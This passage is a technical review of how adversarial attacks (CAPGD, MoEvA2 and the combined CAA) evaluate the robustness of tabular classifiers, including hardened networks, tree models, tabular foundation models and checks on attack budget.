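The 2023 preprint also timed the attacks on networks hardened by training on adversarial examples. Times are in seconds, and a minus sign means CAA was slower than MoEvA2.

| Setting | MoEvA2, standard | CAA, standard | Saved | MoEvA2, hardened | CAA, hardened | Saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| URL, RLN | 77.3 | 16.5 | 79% | 78.5 | 66.6 | 15% |
| URL, TabTransformer | 77.5 | 13.7 | 82% | 72.6 | 62.5 | 14% |
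| URL, VIME | 76.0 | 44.4 | 42% | 74.9 | 61.6 | 18% |
| LCLD, RLN | 54.0 | 5.5 | 90% | 59.5 | 51.7 | 13% |
| LCLD, TabTransformer | 126.2 | 73.3 | 42% | 129.3 | 126.0 | 3% |
| LCLD, VIME | 51.7 | 10.9 | 79% | 52.6 | 19.5 | 63% |
| CTU, RLN | 102.8 | 114.7 | −12% | 101.6 | 114.2 | −12% |
| CTU, TabTransformer | 105.3 | 115.7 | −10% | 104.7 | 115.6 | −10% |
| CTU, VIME | 111.8 | 117.0 | −5% | 112.2 | 120.3 | −7% |

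Hardening barely changes how long MoEvA2 takes on a given number of records, because the search runs for the same number of generations whether or not it succeeds. But CAA passes more records to MoEvA2 after hardening, so its time saving over the six URL and LCLD networks together falls from 64% to 17%. VIME on LCLD is the exception, because gradient attacks still break it easily after hardening.

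The preprint's text gives the largest speed-up as five times, but its table shows a speed-up of nearly ten times for the standard RLN loan network (from 54.0 seconds to 5.5).

The 2025 accuracies in *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* show the same change in the share of examples that survive CAPGD. Based on those accuracies, 12% of phishing addresses survive on the standard RLN network and 85% on the hardened one.

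The cost model shows why no tuning of CAPGD can fully solve this. CAA's speed-up over MoEvA2 is T_M / (T_G + s·T_M), which is always less than 1/s. Every record that survives the whole of CAA has also survived CAPGD, so s cannot be smaller than CAA's robust accuracy divided by clean accuracy. It follows that

speed-up < clean accuracy / robust accuracy under CAA

For a model with 90% clean accuracy and 80% robust accuracy, the combination can speed up testing by a factor of at most 1.125. Large savings are possible only on models that are easy to fool. Someone developing a defence should therefore allow T_G + T_M for each test and expect tests to take longer as the defence improves.

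The preprint gives two conflicting figures for the share of attacked records that the gradient attacks broke on the standard TabTransformer loan network, 32.4% and 43.3%. Under the cost model, CAA would have taken about 88 seconds if the share had been 32.4%. It took 73 seconds, which fits 43.3%.

Small differences in time can't support this kind of reasoning. On the hardened RLN loan network, the two gradient attacks together broke at most 3% of the records, yet CAA finished 13% sooner than MoEvA2. Such a small reduction in the records left to search cannot explain a gap of nearly 8 seconds, and neither can the confidence intervals. Conditions on the machine may have differed between the runs.

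### When to skip the first stage

A tester has to skip CAPGD if the model has no usable gradients, as with random forests. Otherwise it is usually better to keep it, because it adds at most about a tenth to the search time and may make most of the search unnecessary.

A short trial can identify the exceptions. The tester runs CAPGD on 100 randomly chosen records and compares the share it breaks with T_G / T_M, which the tester estimates by timing both attacks on a few dozen records. If CAPGD breaks none of the 100, the true share could still be as high as 3%, since at that rate a sample of 100 would contain no breakable record about 5% of the time. In most settings of the main study, a 3% share would save less time than CAPGD takes to run.

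The break-even point accounts only for time. If CAPGD breaks only a few records in the trial, it is still worth keeping, because MoEvA2 may miss them. Skipping CAPGD is safe for a model like the CTU networks, where it breaks no records. Even then, the tester should first check whether CAPGD fails because of the constraints or a mistake in the settings.

CAPGD's result doesn't depend on how long MoEvA2 runs, so a tester who wants to try several search lengths on the same model can run CAPGD once, save the examples that it failed to attack, and run each MoEvA2 search on only those. In TabularBench, the tester has to call the MoEvA2 class directly and check its results separately.

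The second stage, MoEvA2, can be skipped when CAPGD alone shows that a model is not robust enough. For example, if a lender requires a robust accuracy of at least 50%, the standard RLN loan network fails after one second of CAPGD, which reduces its robust accuracy to 0.2%, and MoEvA2 could only lower that figure.

### Hardware and batch size

*Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues, 2025) defines an attack's efficiency by its computation time, memory use and number of queries to the model. The number of queries is the easiest to compare between laboratories because it doesn't depend on the machine. For TabTransformer on URL, CAA makes 88% fewer predictions than MoEvA2 alone but saves only 77% of the time. The difference is overhead that another machine or program might not have.

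The 2023 and 2024 durations come from runs on 32 cores of an AMD server. On four cores, a search that divides its records evenly between them could take up to eight times as long. CAPGD would probably slow down less because it processes many records in one calculation. T_G / T_M would then fall, and running CAPGD first would save more time. A longer search or a larger population has the same effect.

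Using a graphics processor (GPU) could raise or lower the ratio. CAPGD is well suited to a GPU because it can calculate gradients for thousands of records at once. MoEvA2 benefits less if each job sends the model only the 100 offspring of one record at a time, because such small batches leave most of the GPU unused. Combining the offspring of many records into one batch would speed up MoEvA2 and reduce the advantage of running CAPGD first.

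With large models, predictions take up most of the running time. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* attacks two pretrained models, TabPFNv2 and TabICL, which process thousands of training records each time they make a prediction. A complete CAA run takes about an hour on an NVIDIA L40S GPU, and MoEvA2 uses more than 90% of the resources. An average of 54% of records survive CAPGD across the six pairings of model and dataset, based on the published accuracies. If the hour is typical of all six, MoEvA2 alone would take roughly 100 minutes, so CAPGD would save about 40 minutes per run. On small networks, CAPGD would save less than a minute if the same share of records survived.

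Batch size affects the running time of both stages. CAPGD runs faster with larger batches until the gradients no longer fit in memory. The MoEvA2 class also accepts a batch size, and if each batch has to finish before the next one starts, some jobs are idle in the last round whenever the batch doesn't divide evenly among them. With 32 jobs, a batch of 96 records takes three full rounds, but a batch of 100 needs a fourth round with only four jobs busy. Larger test sets also spread the start-up cost over more records, which brings the measured times closer to the formula.

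Anyone comparing CAA with MoEvA2 should run both on the same machine with the same number of jobs, and report the number of records, the share that survived CAPGD and the time for each stage. Another tester can then estimate the saving on different hardware by putting their own T_G and T_M into the formula.

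## Hardened networks, tree models and pretrained tabular models

On most standard networks outside the botnet data, CAPGD succeeds on most of the vulnerable records and MoEvA2 adds a few more. On networks trained to resist attacks, MoEvA2 can account for most of the successful attacks. On tree models it accounts for all of them, because CAPGD needs gradients and tree models have none. On one pretrained model, CAPGD finds few of the weaknesses that MoEvA2 finds. Two models with the same CAA score may therefore have been tested in very different ways.

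### Adversarially trained networks

In adversarial training, the developer attacks the network as it learns and trains it on the altered records with their original labels. The network learns to classify each record and the small neighbourhood around it correctly.

In the 2023 preprint, Simonetto and colleagues hardened nine networks in this way, using altered records that ignored the feature constraints. On eight of them, robust accuracy under CAA was within 0.5 points of that under MoEvA2. Three of these eight are botnet networks (CTU), on which gradient attacks had never succeeded even before hardening. Hardening made a much larger difference on the phishing networks (URL). The standard RLN network had a robust accuracy of 12.3% under CAA and 23.6% under MoEvA2, a gap of 11.3 points. After hardening, the figures were 56.2% and 56.3%.

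The exception was VIME on the loan data (LCLD), where accuracy was 22.6% under MoEvA2 and 14.7% under CAA. CAA still included CPGD at that time, and CPGD was much stronger than CAPGD on this network, so it probably caused most of the difference.

*On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* reports separate CAPGD and CAA scores for standard and hardened networks, using the newer chain without CPGD. The differences between those scores give each stage's contribution as a percentage of all tested records.

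| Setting | Training | Clean accuracy | Broken by CAPGD | Then broken by MoEvA2 | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| URL, RLN | Standard | 94.4 | 82.9 | 0.9 | 10.6 |
| URL, RLN | Hardened | 95.2 | 13.9 | 29.0 | 52.3 |
| URL, TabTransformer | Standard | 93.6 | 84.2 | 1.1 | 8.3 |
| URL, TabTransformer | Hardened | 93.9 | 12.9 | 28.1 | 52.9 |
| LCLD, VIME | Standard | 67.1 | 63.5 | 0.8 | 2.8 |
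| LCLD, VIME | Hardened | 65.1 | 52.3 | 2.6 | 10.2 |
| WIDS, RLN | Standard | 77.5 | 15.4 | 1.2 | 60.9 |
| WIDS, RLN | Hardened | 78.0 | 10.4 | 1.0 | 66.6 |

On the two phishing networks, hardening stops most of CAPGD's attacks, and MoEvA2 then breaks twice as many records as CAPGD does. Since MoEvA2 alone had matched the whole chain on these networks in 2023, their CAA score in effect measures how well MoEvA2 worked, and CAPGD no longer makes up for the records MoEvA2 misses. CAA also saves little time on such networks. On the intensive-care network (WIDS), CAPGD still accounts for most of CAA's successful attacks.

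In the main study, adversarial training raised the TabTransformer loan network's robust accuracy from 7.9% to 70.3%. The hardened network's clean accuracy was 73.9%, so about 95% of the loans it classified correctly were still classified correctly under both attacks. On the same data, adversarial training raised VIME's robust accuracy only from 2.4% to 10.4%.

The strength of the training attack is uncertain. The preprint gives its limit as 4/255, or about 0.016, without naming a norm. If the limit applied to each feature separately, a change to all 63 phishing features would have an L2 length of at most 0.12, about a quarter of the limit used in the test. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* gives a training limit of 0.3 for what appear to be the same phishing networks. Anyone repeating the defence would need to check the code for the limit used.

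### Models whose clean accuracy collapsed

After adversarial training, the TabNet loan network in the main study had clean and robust accuracies of 0.0%. The network misclassified every bad loan even before the attack, so its robust accuracy does not show that CAA succeeded.

In *TabularBench*, Simonetto and colleagues list other measures for what appear to be the same networks. The TabNet loan network predicts that every borrower will repay, and its accuracy is 79.9% because about 80% of the loans were repaid. Its AUC is 0.656, so it still ranks bad loans as riskier than repaid ones more often than chance would. With a lower decision threshold, it would classify some bad loans correctly, which would give CAA examples to attack.

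Partial collapses in clean accuracy are easier to miss. Adversarial training lowered the STG loan network's clean accuracy from 66.4% to 15.6% and its robust accuracy from 53.6% to 12.1%. The share of correctly classified loans that stayed correctly classified under CAA fell only from 81% to 78%, so most of the drop in robust accuracy came from loans the network misclassified even without an attack. Robust accuracy alone would suggest that the defence made the network far easier to fool.

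On the intensive-care data, STG's clean accuracy falls from 77.6% to 62.6% after hardening, which the main study calls a significant loss of performance. In *TabularBench*, the network's AUC is almost the same before and after hardening (0.866 and 0.865), and its accuracy over all patients rises from 78.2% to 87.5%. The hardened network makes a different trade-off and is not necessarily a worse model. It predicts fewer deaths, so it misses more of the patients who die but raises fewer false alarms.

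A shift in the other direction makes a defence look better than it is. Hardening raised the TabNet phishing network's robust accuracy from 11.0% to 91.8%, and the hardened network's clean accuracy is 99.5%. But it also flags about 59% of legitimate addresses as phishing, and its accuracy over both classes is only 70%. To compare two models fairly, a tester can set their thresholds to give the same false-alarm rate and then run CAA on each.

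### Adding synthetic records

Simonetto and colleagues also combined adversarial training with two ways of making extra training records. Cutmix builds a new record by mixing the features of two real ones. CTGAN is a neural network that learns to generate records resembling the real data. Each training batch contained equal shares of real records, synthetic records and altered versions of both.

VIME on the loan data improved most clearly. Its robust accuracy was 10.4% with adversarial training alone, 52.9% with Cutmix added and 76.8% with CTGAN added. According to the clean scores in *TabularBench*, the Cutmix network classifies 68% of all loans correctly, slightly more than the standard network's 65%, so its gain did not come from classifying more loans as bad. The CTGAN network classifies only 54% correctly. It also resists the attack well, and about 96% of the bad loans it classified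 correctly were still classified correctly under attack, but part of its higher score comes from classifying more loans as bad.

Five of the CTGAN networks in the main study have a robust accuracy of exactly 100%. *TabularBench* reports overall accuracies of only 1.6% and 0.7% for two of them, TabNet and VIME on the botnet data. These two have perfect robust accuracy because they label almost all traffic as botnet traffic.

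### Tree models

Random forests and XGBoost make predictions by comparing features with thresholds, such as whether income is above $40,000. A small change in income has no effect until it crosses the threshold, and then the output jumps. The gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere and gives CAPGD no search direction, so CAA runs only MoEvA2 on these models.

The main study compared this direct search with transfer, in which an attacker makes adversarial examples for one model and tries them on another. Simonetto and colleagues ran CAA on each of the five neural networks and tested the resulting records on the tree models. The transfer column shows the lowest robust accuracy that records from any of the five networks produced.

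| Model | Dataset | Clean accuracy | Transfer | Direct search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | URL | 96.2 | 72.4 | 52.7 |
| Random forest | LCLD | 64.3 | 5.3 | 22.3 |
| Random forest | CTU | 95.6 | 95.0 | 92.2 |
| Random forest | WIDS | 52.2 | 14.1 | 5.2 |
| XGBoost | URL | 97.4 | 46.7 | 27.3 |
| XGBoost | LCLD | 68.3 | 9.4 | 9.1 |
| XGBoost | CTU | 97.3 | 97.1 | 76.3 |
| XGBoost | WIDS | 80.4 | 60.7 | 38.0 |

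Direct search is usually stronger, as expected of an attack that can query its target. The random forest for loans is an exception. When MoEvA2 attacks the forest directly, 22.3% of bad loans survive, but only 5.3% survive examples made for a neural network. MoEvA2 therefore missed a valid adversarial example within ε for at least 17 of every 100 bad loans, or about three quarters of those that survived the direct attack.

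The 2025 foundation-model study found the same thing with a similar forest. Direct search left 27.5%, but examples made for the VIME network left 6.5% and those made for RLN left 7.8%.

Neither study explains the result. One likely cause is that most small mutations cross none of the forest's thresholds, so the predicted probability does not change and MoEvA2 has no basis for choosing between them. A neural network trained on the same loans has learned similar patterns, but its output varies smoothly with small changes to the input. CAPGD can use this to move a record well past the network's decision boundary, and the resulting record may cross many of the forest's thresholds at once.

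Anyone testing a tree model should therefore use transferred examples as well as the direct attack. Once CAA has run on a few neural networks, this requires only one prediction per record. The tester should count a record as a failure if the tree misclassifies the original or any altered version. Scoring only the transferred records can hide errors, because a change that causes an error in one model may correct an error in another. In the 2025 study, altering phishing addresses to make the pretrained model TabPFNv2 misclassify them raised VIME's accuracy from 92.5% to 93.8%.

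### Pretrained tabular models

TabPFNv2 and TabICL are transformers pretrained on many synthetic tables. To apply one to a new task, the user supplies labelled rows, called the context, along with the record to classify. The model's weights do not change.

*On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* tested both models on three datasets with the usual CAA settings and five seeds. It excluded the botnet and malware datasets because they have too many features for these models. Each model received a context of up to 10,000 rows. The attacker could see the weights and the context but could change only the record being classified.

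| Model | Dataset | Clean accuracy | After CAPGD | After CAA | Added by MoEvA2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFNv2 | LCLD | 59.7 | 22.4 | 9.0 | 13.4 |
| TabPFNv2 | URL | 97.1 | 47.6 | 25.2 | 22.4 |
| TabPFNv2 | WIDS | 70.7 | 49.2 | 30.8 | 18.4 |
| TabICL | LCLD | 59.6 | 18.5 | 10.2 | 8.3 |
| TabICL | URL | 96.7 | 82.9 | 20.2 | 62.7 |
| TabICL | WIDS | 75.5 | 38.2 | 30.5 | 7.7 |

MoEvA2 contributes more here than on most ordinary networks. On the intensive-care data, it adds 7.7 and 18.4 points, compared with at most 2.4 on the five standard networks in the same study. Its largest contribution is on TabICL for phishing, where robust accuracy is 82.9% under CAPGD alone and 20.2% with both attacks.

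The study's transfer results suggest that CAPGD did so badly on TabICL because TabICL's own gradients are a poor guide to its weaknesses, although the study does not investigate the cause. Phishing addresses altered to fool the small RLN network reduced TabICL's accuracy to 17.5%, lower than the full CAA did when run on TabICL itself. CAPGD had produced about 99% of the successful attacks on RLN, so a gradient attack can find changes that fool TabICL when it follows another model's gradients.

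Transfer also affects how much an attacker needs to know. An attacker with a copy of TabPFNv2 and the exact 10,000 loans in the target's context reduced its accuracy to 9.2%. With a different sample from the same loan data, transferred examples reduced it only to 32.6%. But examples made for an ordinary VIME network reduced it to 9.9%, so keeping the context secret would do little to stop an attacker who has the full training data.

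The study then tried to harden the pretrained models. Its main defence, adversarial in-context learning, replaces rows in the context with adversarial versions and leaves the weights alone. The study made these rows with either CAPGD or the full CAA, and the choice had a large effect. For TabPFNv2 on the phishing data, the robust accuracies were:

| Attack used to build the context | Tested with CAPGD | Tested with CAA |
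|---|---|---|
| None | 47.6 | 25.2 |
| CAPGD | 94.7 | 25.9 |
| CAA | 96.1 | 69.4 |

The defence built with CAPGD gained less than one point when tested with CAA, although it looks almost perfect when tested with CAPGD alone. It had become resistant to CAPGD, but MoEvA2 could still find other valid adversarial examples.

The version built with CAA did much better and beat ordinary adversarial fine-tuning of the weights in all six pairings of model and dataset. But the study tested it with the same two attacks that produced its context. A fair test would include an attack from outside CAA, or examples transferred from other models.

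### A leaderboard that uses one attack

The models on the *TabularBench* leaderboard cover five architectures, standard and adversarial training, and up to six sources of synthetic records. Simonetto and colleagues score them all using CAA with the same settings as in the main study.

Fixed settings stop developers from choosing a weak test for their own defence, but they do not make the scores equally accurate. CAA may find nearly all of one model's weaknesses and miss many of another's. If two models have robust accuracies of 60% and 55% under CAA, the first could still have the lower worst-case robust accuracy. The risk grows when developers train against CAA and submit the models that score best, since this may favour models whose weaknesses CAA misses as well as models that are more robust.

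For the loan data, the benchmark reports a correlation between clean and robust accuracy of 0.15 with standard training and 0.76 with adversarial training. Simonetto and colleagues conclude that the two accuracies go together once a network has been hardened, but part of this correlation follows from how they are measured. If an attack succeeds on only a few records, robust accuracy is almost the same as clean accuracy, so the two have to rise and fall together.

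A leaderboard with this many models could reduce its dependence on CAA with little extra computation. It could test the adversarial examples made for each model on all the others trained on the same dataset and count every success, whichever model the example came from. Publishing CAPGD and CAA scores side by side would also reveal models like TabICL, on which one stage produces nearly all the successful attacks.

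### Fraud detection under different protocols

*FraudBench* (Zeng, Bi and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the handling of constraints affects the result. It used CAPGD without MoEvA2 and limited changes to 0.1 in the L∞ norm on standardised features, so its figures are not comparable with CAA scores at 0.5 in L2. It ran the same attack in several ways on a neural network for Lending Club loans and counted the altered records that were valid and changed the prediction.

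| How the attack handled constraints | Valid records with a changed prediction |
|---|---|
| Ignored them, then discarded invalid records | 3.7 |
| Recalculated the instalment after every step | 2,071.0 |
| Also froze features that the borrower cannot change | 2,832.3 |

The counts are averages over three seeds. The attack changed about 2,830 predictions both when it only recalculated the instalment and when it also froze features. Freezing features raised the count because it made all of those records valid, probably by preventing changes that broke other rules.

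Zeng and colleagues describe the attack that produced the 3.7 figure as unmodified CAPGD, but by their account it enforces no constraints while it runs. CAPGD as Simonetto and colleagues defined it subtracts penalties and repairs equations at every iteration. The instalment correction in *FraudBench* does the same job as that repair, so the 3.7 comes from a gradient attack without CAPGD's main adaptations to tabular data.

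Limiting the attacker had the opposite effect on IEEE-CIS, a dataset of online transactions. Repairing the categorical features raised the count from 0 to 93.7, but freezing the features outside the attacker's control cut it to 4.3. On that data, the model apparently relies on information that a fraudster cannot easily alter, so a test without the immutability rules could badly overstate the danger.

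For XGBoost, Zeng and colleagues ran Square Attack, the gradient-free attack from AutoAttack, and treated the CAPGD rows as results without an attack. On IEEE-CIS, XGBoost ranked last of three models when they counted every altered record and first when they discarded the invalid ones. They did not run a version of Square Attack that searched for valid records from the start, so these rankings don't measure its effect.

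Zeng and colleagues also tested adversarial training, measured by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is higher when a model ranks bad loans above good ones. With the instalment correction and frozen features, CAPGD reduced the undefended loan network's score from 0.308 to 0.105, while the hardened network scored 0.316 under the same attack. But CAPGD generated both the training and the test examples, at the same limit. The TabPFNv2 result shows how misleading such a test can be. They leave a comparison with MoEvA2 and CAA to future work.

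## Checking whether the attack was given enough budget

CAA's default settings are too low for some models, and a tester can't tell which from the reported robust accuracy alone. To find out, the tester can give the attack more generations, CAPGD iterations or seeds and check whether robust accuracy falls. More generations should come first, because adding them has lowered measured robustness more than any other increase in effort. Raising the perturbation limit ε can also expose a faulty search, but it is a different kind of test because it changes which records count as successes.

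### More generations

In the main study, Simonetto and colleagues reran CAA with 50, 200 and 1,000 generations of MoEvA2 instead of the default 100, and left CAPGD unchanged. The table gives robust accuracy in percent.

| Dataset | Network | 50 | 100 | 200 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| URL | TabTransformer | 9.3 | 8.9 | 7.0 | 3.8 |
| URL | RLN | 11.3 | 10.8 | 9.9 | 9.1 |
| URL | VIME | 53.8 | 49.5 | 34.7 | 28.5 |
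| URL | STG | 64.5 | 58.0 | 48.2 | 43.7 |
| URL | TabNet | 14.0 | 11.0 | 5.9 | 0.3 |
| LCLD | TabTransformer | 10.6 | 7.9 | 8.3 | 10.5 |
| LCLD | RLN | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| LCLD | VIME | 2.3 | 2.4 | 2.5 | 2.6 |
| LCLD | STG | 53.7 | 53.6 | 53.5 | 53.6 |
| LCLD | TabNet | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| CTU | TabTransformer | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.1 |
| CTU | RLN | 95.8 | 94.0 | 24.1 | 0.0 |
| CTU | VIME | 76.0 | 40.8 | 6.0 | 0.2 |
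| CTU | STG | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 |
| CTU | TabNet | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| WIDS | TabTransformer | 46.5 | 45.9 | 44.8 | 41.2 |
| WIDS | RLN | 61.7 | 60.9 | 60.2 | 56.7 |
| WIDS | VIME | 50.5 | 50.3 | 49.9 | 48.7 |
| WIDS | STG | 63.9 | 63.8 | 63.2 | 61.6 |
| WIDS | TabNet | 6.9 | 5.3 | 2.5 | 0.9 |

Averaged over the 20 settings, robust accuracy is 37.7% at 100 generations, 30.6% at 200 and 27.6% at 1,000.

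According to the paper's appendix, more generations reduce robust accuracy in only 4 of the 20 settings: VIME and STG on URL, and VIME and RLN on CTU. But in the table, accuracy falls in 13 settings when generations increase from 100 to 1,000, rises in 3 and stays the same in 4. In 12 of those 13 settings, the fall is larger than the published confidence intervals can explain. The four settings listed in the appendix have the largest falls, of 14 to 94 points. Accuracy for TabNet on URL also falls from 11.0% to 0.3%, so the longer search succeeded on nearly every record where the default search had failed.

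The RLN botnet detector, whose accuracy goes from 94.0% to 0.0%, also shows the danger of stopping too early. Going from 50 to 100 generations lowered accuracy by only 1.8 points, which a tester could easily have taken for convergence, but going from 100 to 200 lowered it by 70 points. MoEvA2 probably needs many generations to assemble a change that flips the prediction, and robust accuracy doesn't change until the flip happens. A tester can track progress before then by recording, for each survivor, the lowest probability of the correct class among valid candidates within ε. If that probability is still falling, the search needs more time.

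Even 1,000 generations may not be enough. In 11 of the 20 settings, the last increase, from 200 to 1,000, lowered accuracy by more than a point. The longer search is practical on networks of this size. MoEvA2 takes 98 seconds for the RLN botnet detector with the default number of generations, so 1,000 generations should take about 16 minutes on the same machine.

### More queries against hardened networks

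In the 2023 preprint, Simonetto and colleagues ran MoEvA2 without the gradient attacks and measured the robust accuracy of the adversarially trained networks. They varied the number of generations and the number of offspring per generation. Multiplying the two gives the number of queries per record.

| Dataset | Network | 50 × 50 | 100 × 100 | 100 × 200 | 200 × 100 | 200 × 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
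| URL | RLN | 83.4 | 56.3 | 43.1 | 42.4 | 40.3 |
| URL | TabTransformer | 82.7 | 56.8 | 44.5 | 44.1 | 41.5 |
| URL | VIME | 83.6 | 70.0 | 62.0 | 61.3 | 58.9 |
| LCLD | RLN | 67.3 | 66.2 | 66.3 | 66.4 | 66.4 |
| LCLD | TabTransformer | 71.7 | 71.3 | 71.5 | 71.5 | 71.4 |
| LCLD | VIME | 31.4 | 22.6 | 24.0 | 24.7 | 24.9 |
| CTU | RLN | 97.2 | 97.1 | 97.0 | 96.9 | 96.8 |
| CTU | TabTransformer | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 |
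| CTU | VIME | 94.9 | 94.0 | 92.8 | 92.4 | 90.7 |

According to the preprint's text, quadrupling the default budget halves the accuracy of the hardened RLN and TabTransformer networks on URL. The table shows a smaller drop for each, a little over a quarter, or 15 or 16 percentage points. Even by the table's figures, the networks looked more robust at the default budget than they were because the search was too short.

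A short search can also make a defence look less effective than it is. At 10,000 queries, the standard RLN botnet detector has a robust accuracy of 94.0% and the adversarially trained one 97.1%, so the training seems to add only 3 points. At 40,000 queries, the standard detector falls to 1.0%, while the adversarially trained one stays at 96.8%.

In *TabularBench*, Simonetto and colleagues applied the same range of generations to networks trained with both adversarial and synthetic records. They chose the highest-scoring model for each architecture and found that these models stayed robust under longer searches. The highest-scoring models most need a longer search because the default attack may have missed more of their weaknesses.

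### When more generations make the attack weaker

On the loan data (LCLD), a longer search can do worse. TabTransformer's robust accuracy rises from 7.9% at 100 generations to 10.5% at 1,000. The network is the same in both runs, so the longer search must have failed to return some valid adversarial examples that a shorter one would have returned.

Simonetto and colleagues attribute the loss to how MoEvA2 chooses survivors. Late in a search, the whole population may be on the Pareto front, the set of candidates that no other candidate dominates. The algorithm then has to discard some candidates even though none is worse than another overall, and it chooses which to discard so that the population stays spread out.

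Suppose these three candidates are on the front, the decision threshold is 50% and ε is 0.5.

| Candidate | Probability of correct class | Distance | Penalty | Valid adversarial example? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45% | 0.48 | 0 | Yes |
| B | 80% | 0.10 | 0 | No |
| C | 5% | 0.40 | 2 | No |

None of A, B and C dominates another. If there is room for only two, the algorithm may keep B and C because they are further apart, and discard A, the only success. The three objectives don't identify A as a success because the comparison doesn't use the threshold or ε.

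Simonetto and colleagues tested this explanation by repeating the search on the TabTransformer loan network with a population ten times the usual 203. The success rate peaked at 100 generations with the usual population. It rose more slowly with the larger one but never fell, and the search took 3.4 times as long.

An archive would be a remedy that takes less computation. Whenever MoEvA2 scores a candidate that is valid, within ε and misclassified, the program could save a copy outside the population. This needs no extra queries because the model has already made the prediction. With a fixed seed, a longer search could then never return fewer successes than a shorter one. The program could also stop attacking a record after its first success, which would greatly reduce the computation needed for 1,000 generations on weak models. Nobody has published a test of this change, but it follows directly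 from the explanation above.

CAA already has a partial archive because it stores CAPGD's successful examples before MoEvA2 starts. In the 2023 preprint, quadrupling MoEvA2's budget raised the standard RLN loan network's accuracy under attack from 0.6% to 7.6%. In the main study's table for full CAA, RLN's accuracy is 0.0% at every search length, since CAPGD alone succeeds on almost all of those loans.

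### A larger perturbation limit

Every record within distance 1 of the original is also within distance 5. Any valid adversarial example at ε = 1 is therefore also valid at ε = 5, so worst-case robust accuracy cannot rise as ε grows. If the measured accuracy rises, the attack has missed examples at the larger ε that it found at the smaller one.

Simonetto and colleagues ran CAA at four limits. Accuracy rose between ε = 1 and ε = 5 in the first five settings below. The last two are for comparison.

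| Setting | ε = 0.25 | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 | ε = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LCLD, STG | 59.5 | 53.6 | 38.5 | 48.9 |
| LCLD, TabTransformer | 23.8 | 7.9 | 2.2 | 7.1 |
| WIDS, TabNet | 29.4 | 5.3 | 1.9 | 5.2 |
| LCLD, VIME | 17.0 | 2.4 | 0.3 | 2.2 |
| LCLD, RLN | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| WIDS, STG | 70.3 | 63.8 | 50.2 | 7.8 |
| CTU, RLN | 95.2 | 94.0 | 94.0 | 94.0 |

For the STG loan network, the argument is:

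worst case at ε = 5 ≤ worst case at ε = 1 ≤ 38.5%

Accuracy under CAA was 48.9% at ε = 5, so the attack missed valid adversarial examples for at least 10.4% of the tested loans. The share missed could be much larger, since the run at ε = 1 may also have missed some. This proves a failure only at ε = 5. Accuracy never rises between 0.25 and 0.5, so the test shows no such failure at the usual limit, but passing it doesn't prove that the search is complete.

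Simonetto and colleagues suggest that the constraints may be incoherent, meaning that the bounds on single features can conflict with the relationships between features. Suppose the largest loan in the training data is $40,000 and the largest instalment is $1,200. At 1% a month over 36 months, a $40,000 loan has an instalment of $1,328.57. The loan amount is within its bounds, but the instalment required by the formula exceeds its upper bound. A large ε lets the attack reach such regions, which a small ε would exclude.

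If robust accuracy rises with ε, CAPGD is probably the cause. The published version of MoEvA2 doesn't use ε during its search, so a larger ε only means that more of the same candidates are accepted. In the 2023 preprint, robust accuracy under MoEvA2 never rose with ε on any of the 18 standard and hardened networks, but under each gradient attack it sometimes did. CAPGD's first step is 2ε, which is 10 at the largest ε, and ten iterations leave little time to shorten it. A tester can avoid this by also running CAPGD at half and a quarter of the chosen ε, which takes only seconds, and counting every success.

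Accuracy that stays flat as ε grows is harder to interpret, because either a robust model or a stuck search can produce it. The RLN botnet detector stays at 94.0% from ε = 0.5 to ε = 5 because the search was stuck. With 1,000 generations, the attack succeeds on every record even at ε = 0.5.

We can learn little about the model itself from scores at ε = 5. If every input runs from 0 to 1 and 19 of the 47 LCLD inputs are fixed, the largest possible change is √28, or about 5.3, so the limit excludes almost nothing and an altered record may no longer belong to its original class. *TabularBench* reports that TabNet networks for URL, trained with adversarial and synthetic records, keep more than 40% robust accuracy at ε = 5. One of these networks, trained with CTGAN records, still accepts about 80% of legitimate addresses. Any accepted address that is within a distance of 5 of a phishing address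 and has the same fixed features would count as a successful attack, so searching the dataset for such addresses could show whether CAA missed easy examples.

### More CAPGD iterations

Extra gradient iterations have a small effect on the whole chain. Between 10 and 100 iterations, the largest fall in the main study is 3.7 points, from 5.3% to 1.6% for TabNet on WIDS, although the text gives 3.5 for this network. The average over the 20 settings falls from 37.7% to 36.6% at 20 iterations and 36.5% at 100. Twenty iterations therefore give most of the benefit and take twice CAPGD's usual time, which is a few seconds.

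Adding iterations can affect CAPGD alone much more than it affects CAA. In the 2023 preprint, raising the number of iterations from 10 to 100 lowered the standard RLN loan network's robust accuracy under CAPGD from 26.5% to 0.3%. Robust accuracy under CAA barely changed, because that version of CAA ran CPGD first, and CPGD alone lowered it to 1.9%. The current version doesn't include CPGD, but more CAPGD iterations can still be worthwhile because they leave fewer records for the slow evolutionary search.

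CAPGD's checkpoints for halving the step size depend on the total number of iterations, so a longer run can follow a different path from a shorter one instead of continuing it. That may be why TabNet's accuracy under attack on URL was higher with 100 iterations (10.5%) than with 20 (9.3%). A tester who tries several run lengths should keep the successful attacks from all of them.

Extra gradient iterations barely help against hardened phishing networks. In the preprint, RLN's accuracy under CAA stayed at 56.2% when the iterations rose from 10 to 100, while quadrupling MoEvA2's queries lowered accuracy under that attack by 16 points. A tester who increased only the gradient budget would have wrongly concluded that the attack had converged.

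### Pooling the seeds

A record that falls in only one of several runs is still vulnerable, so a tester should count it as broken. Let n be the number of tested records, m the number that the model misclassified before the attack, and S_i the set that run i broke. Then:

pooled robust accuracy = 1 − (m + |S_1 ∪ S_2 ∪ … ∪ S_k|) / n

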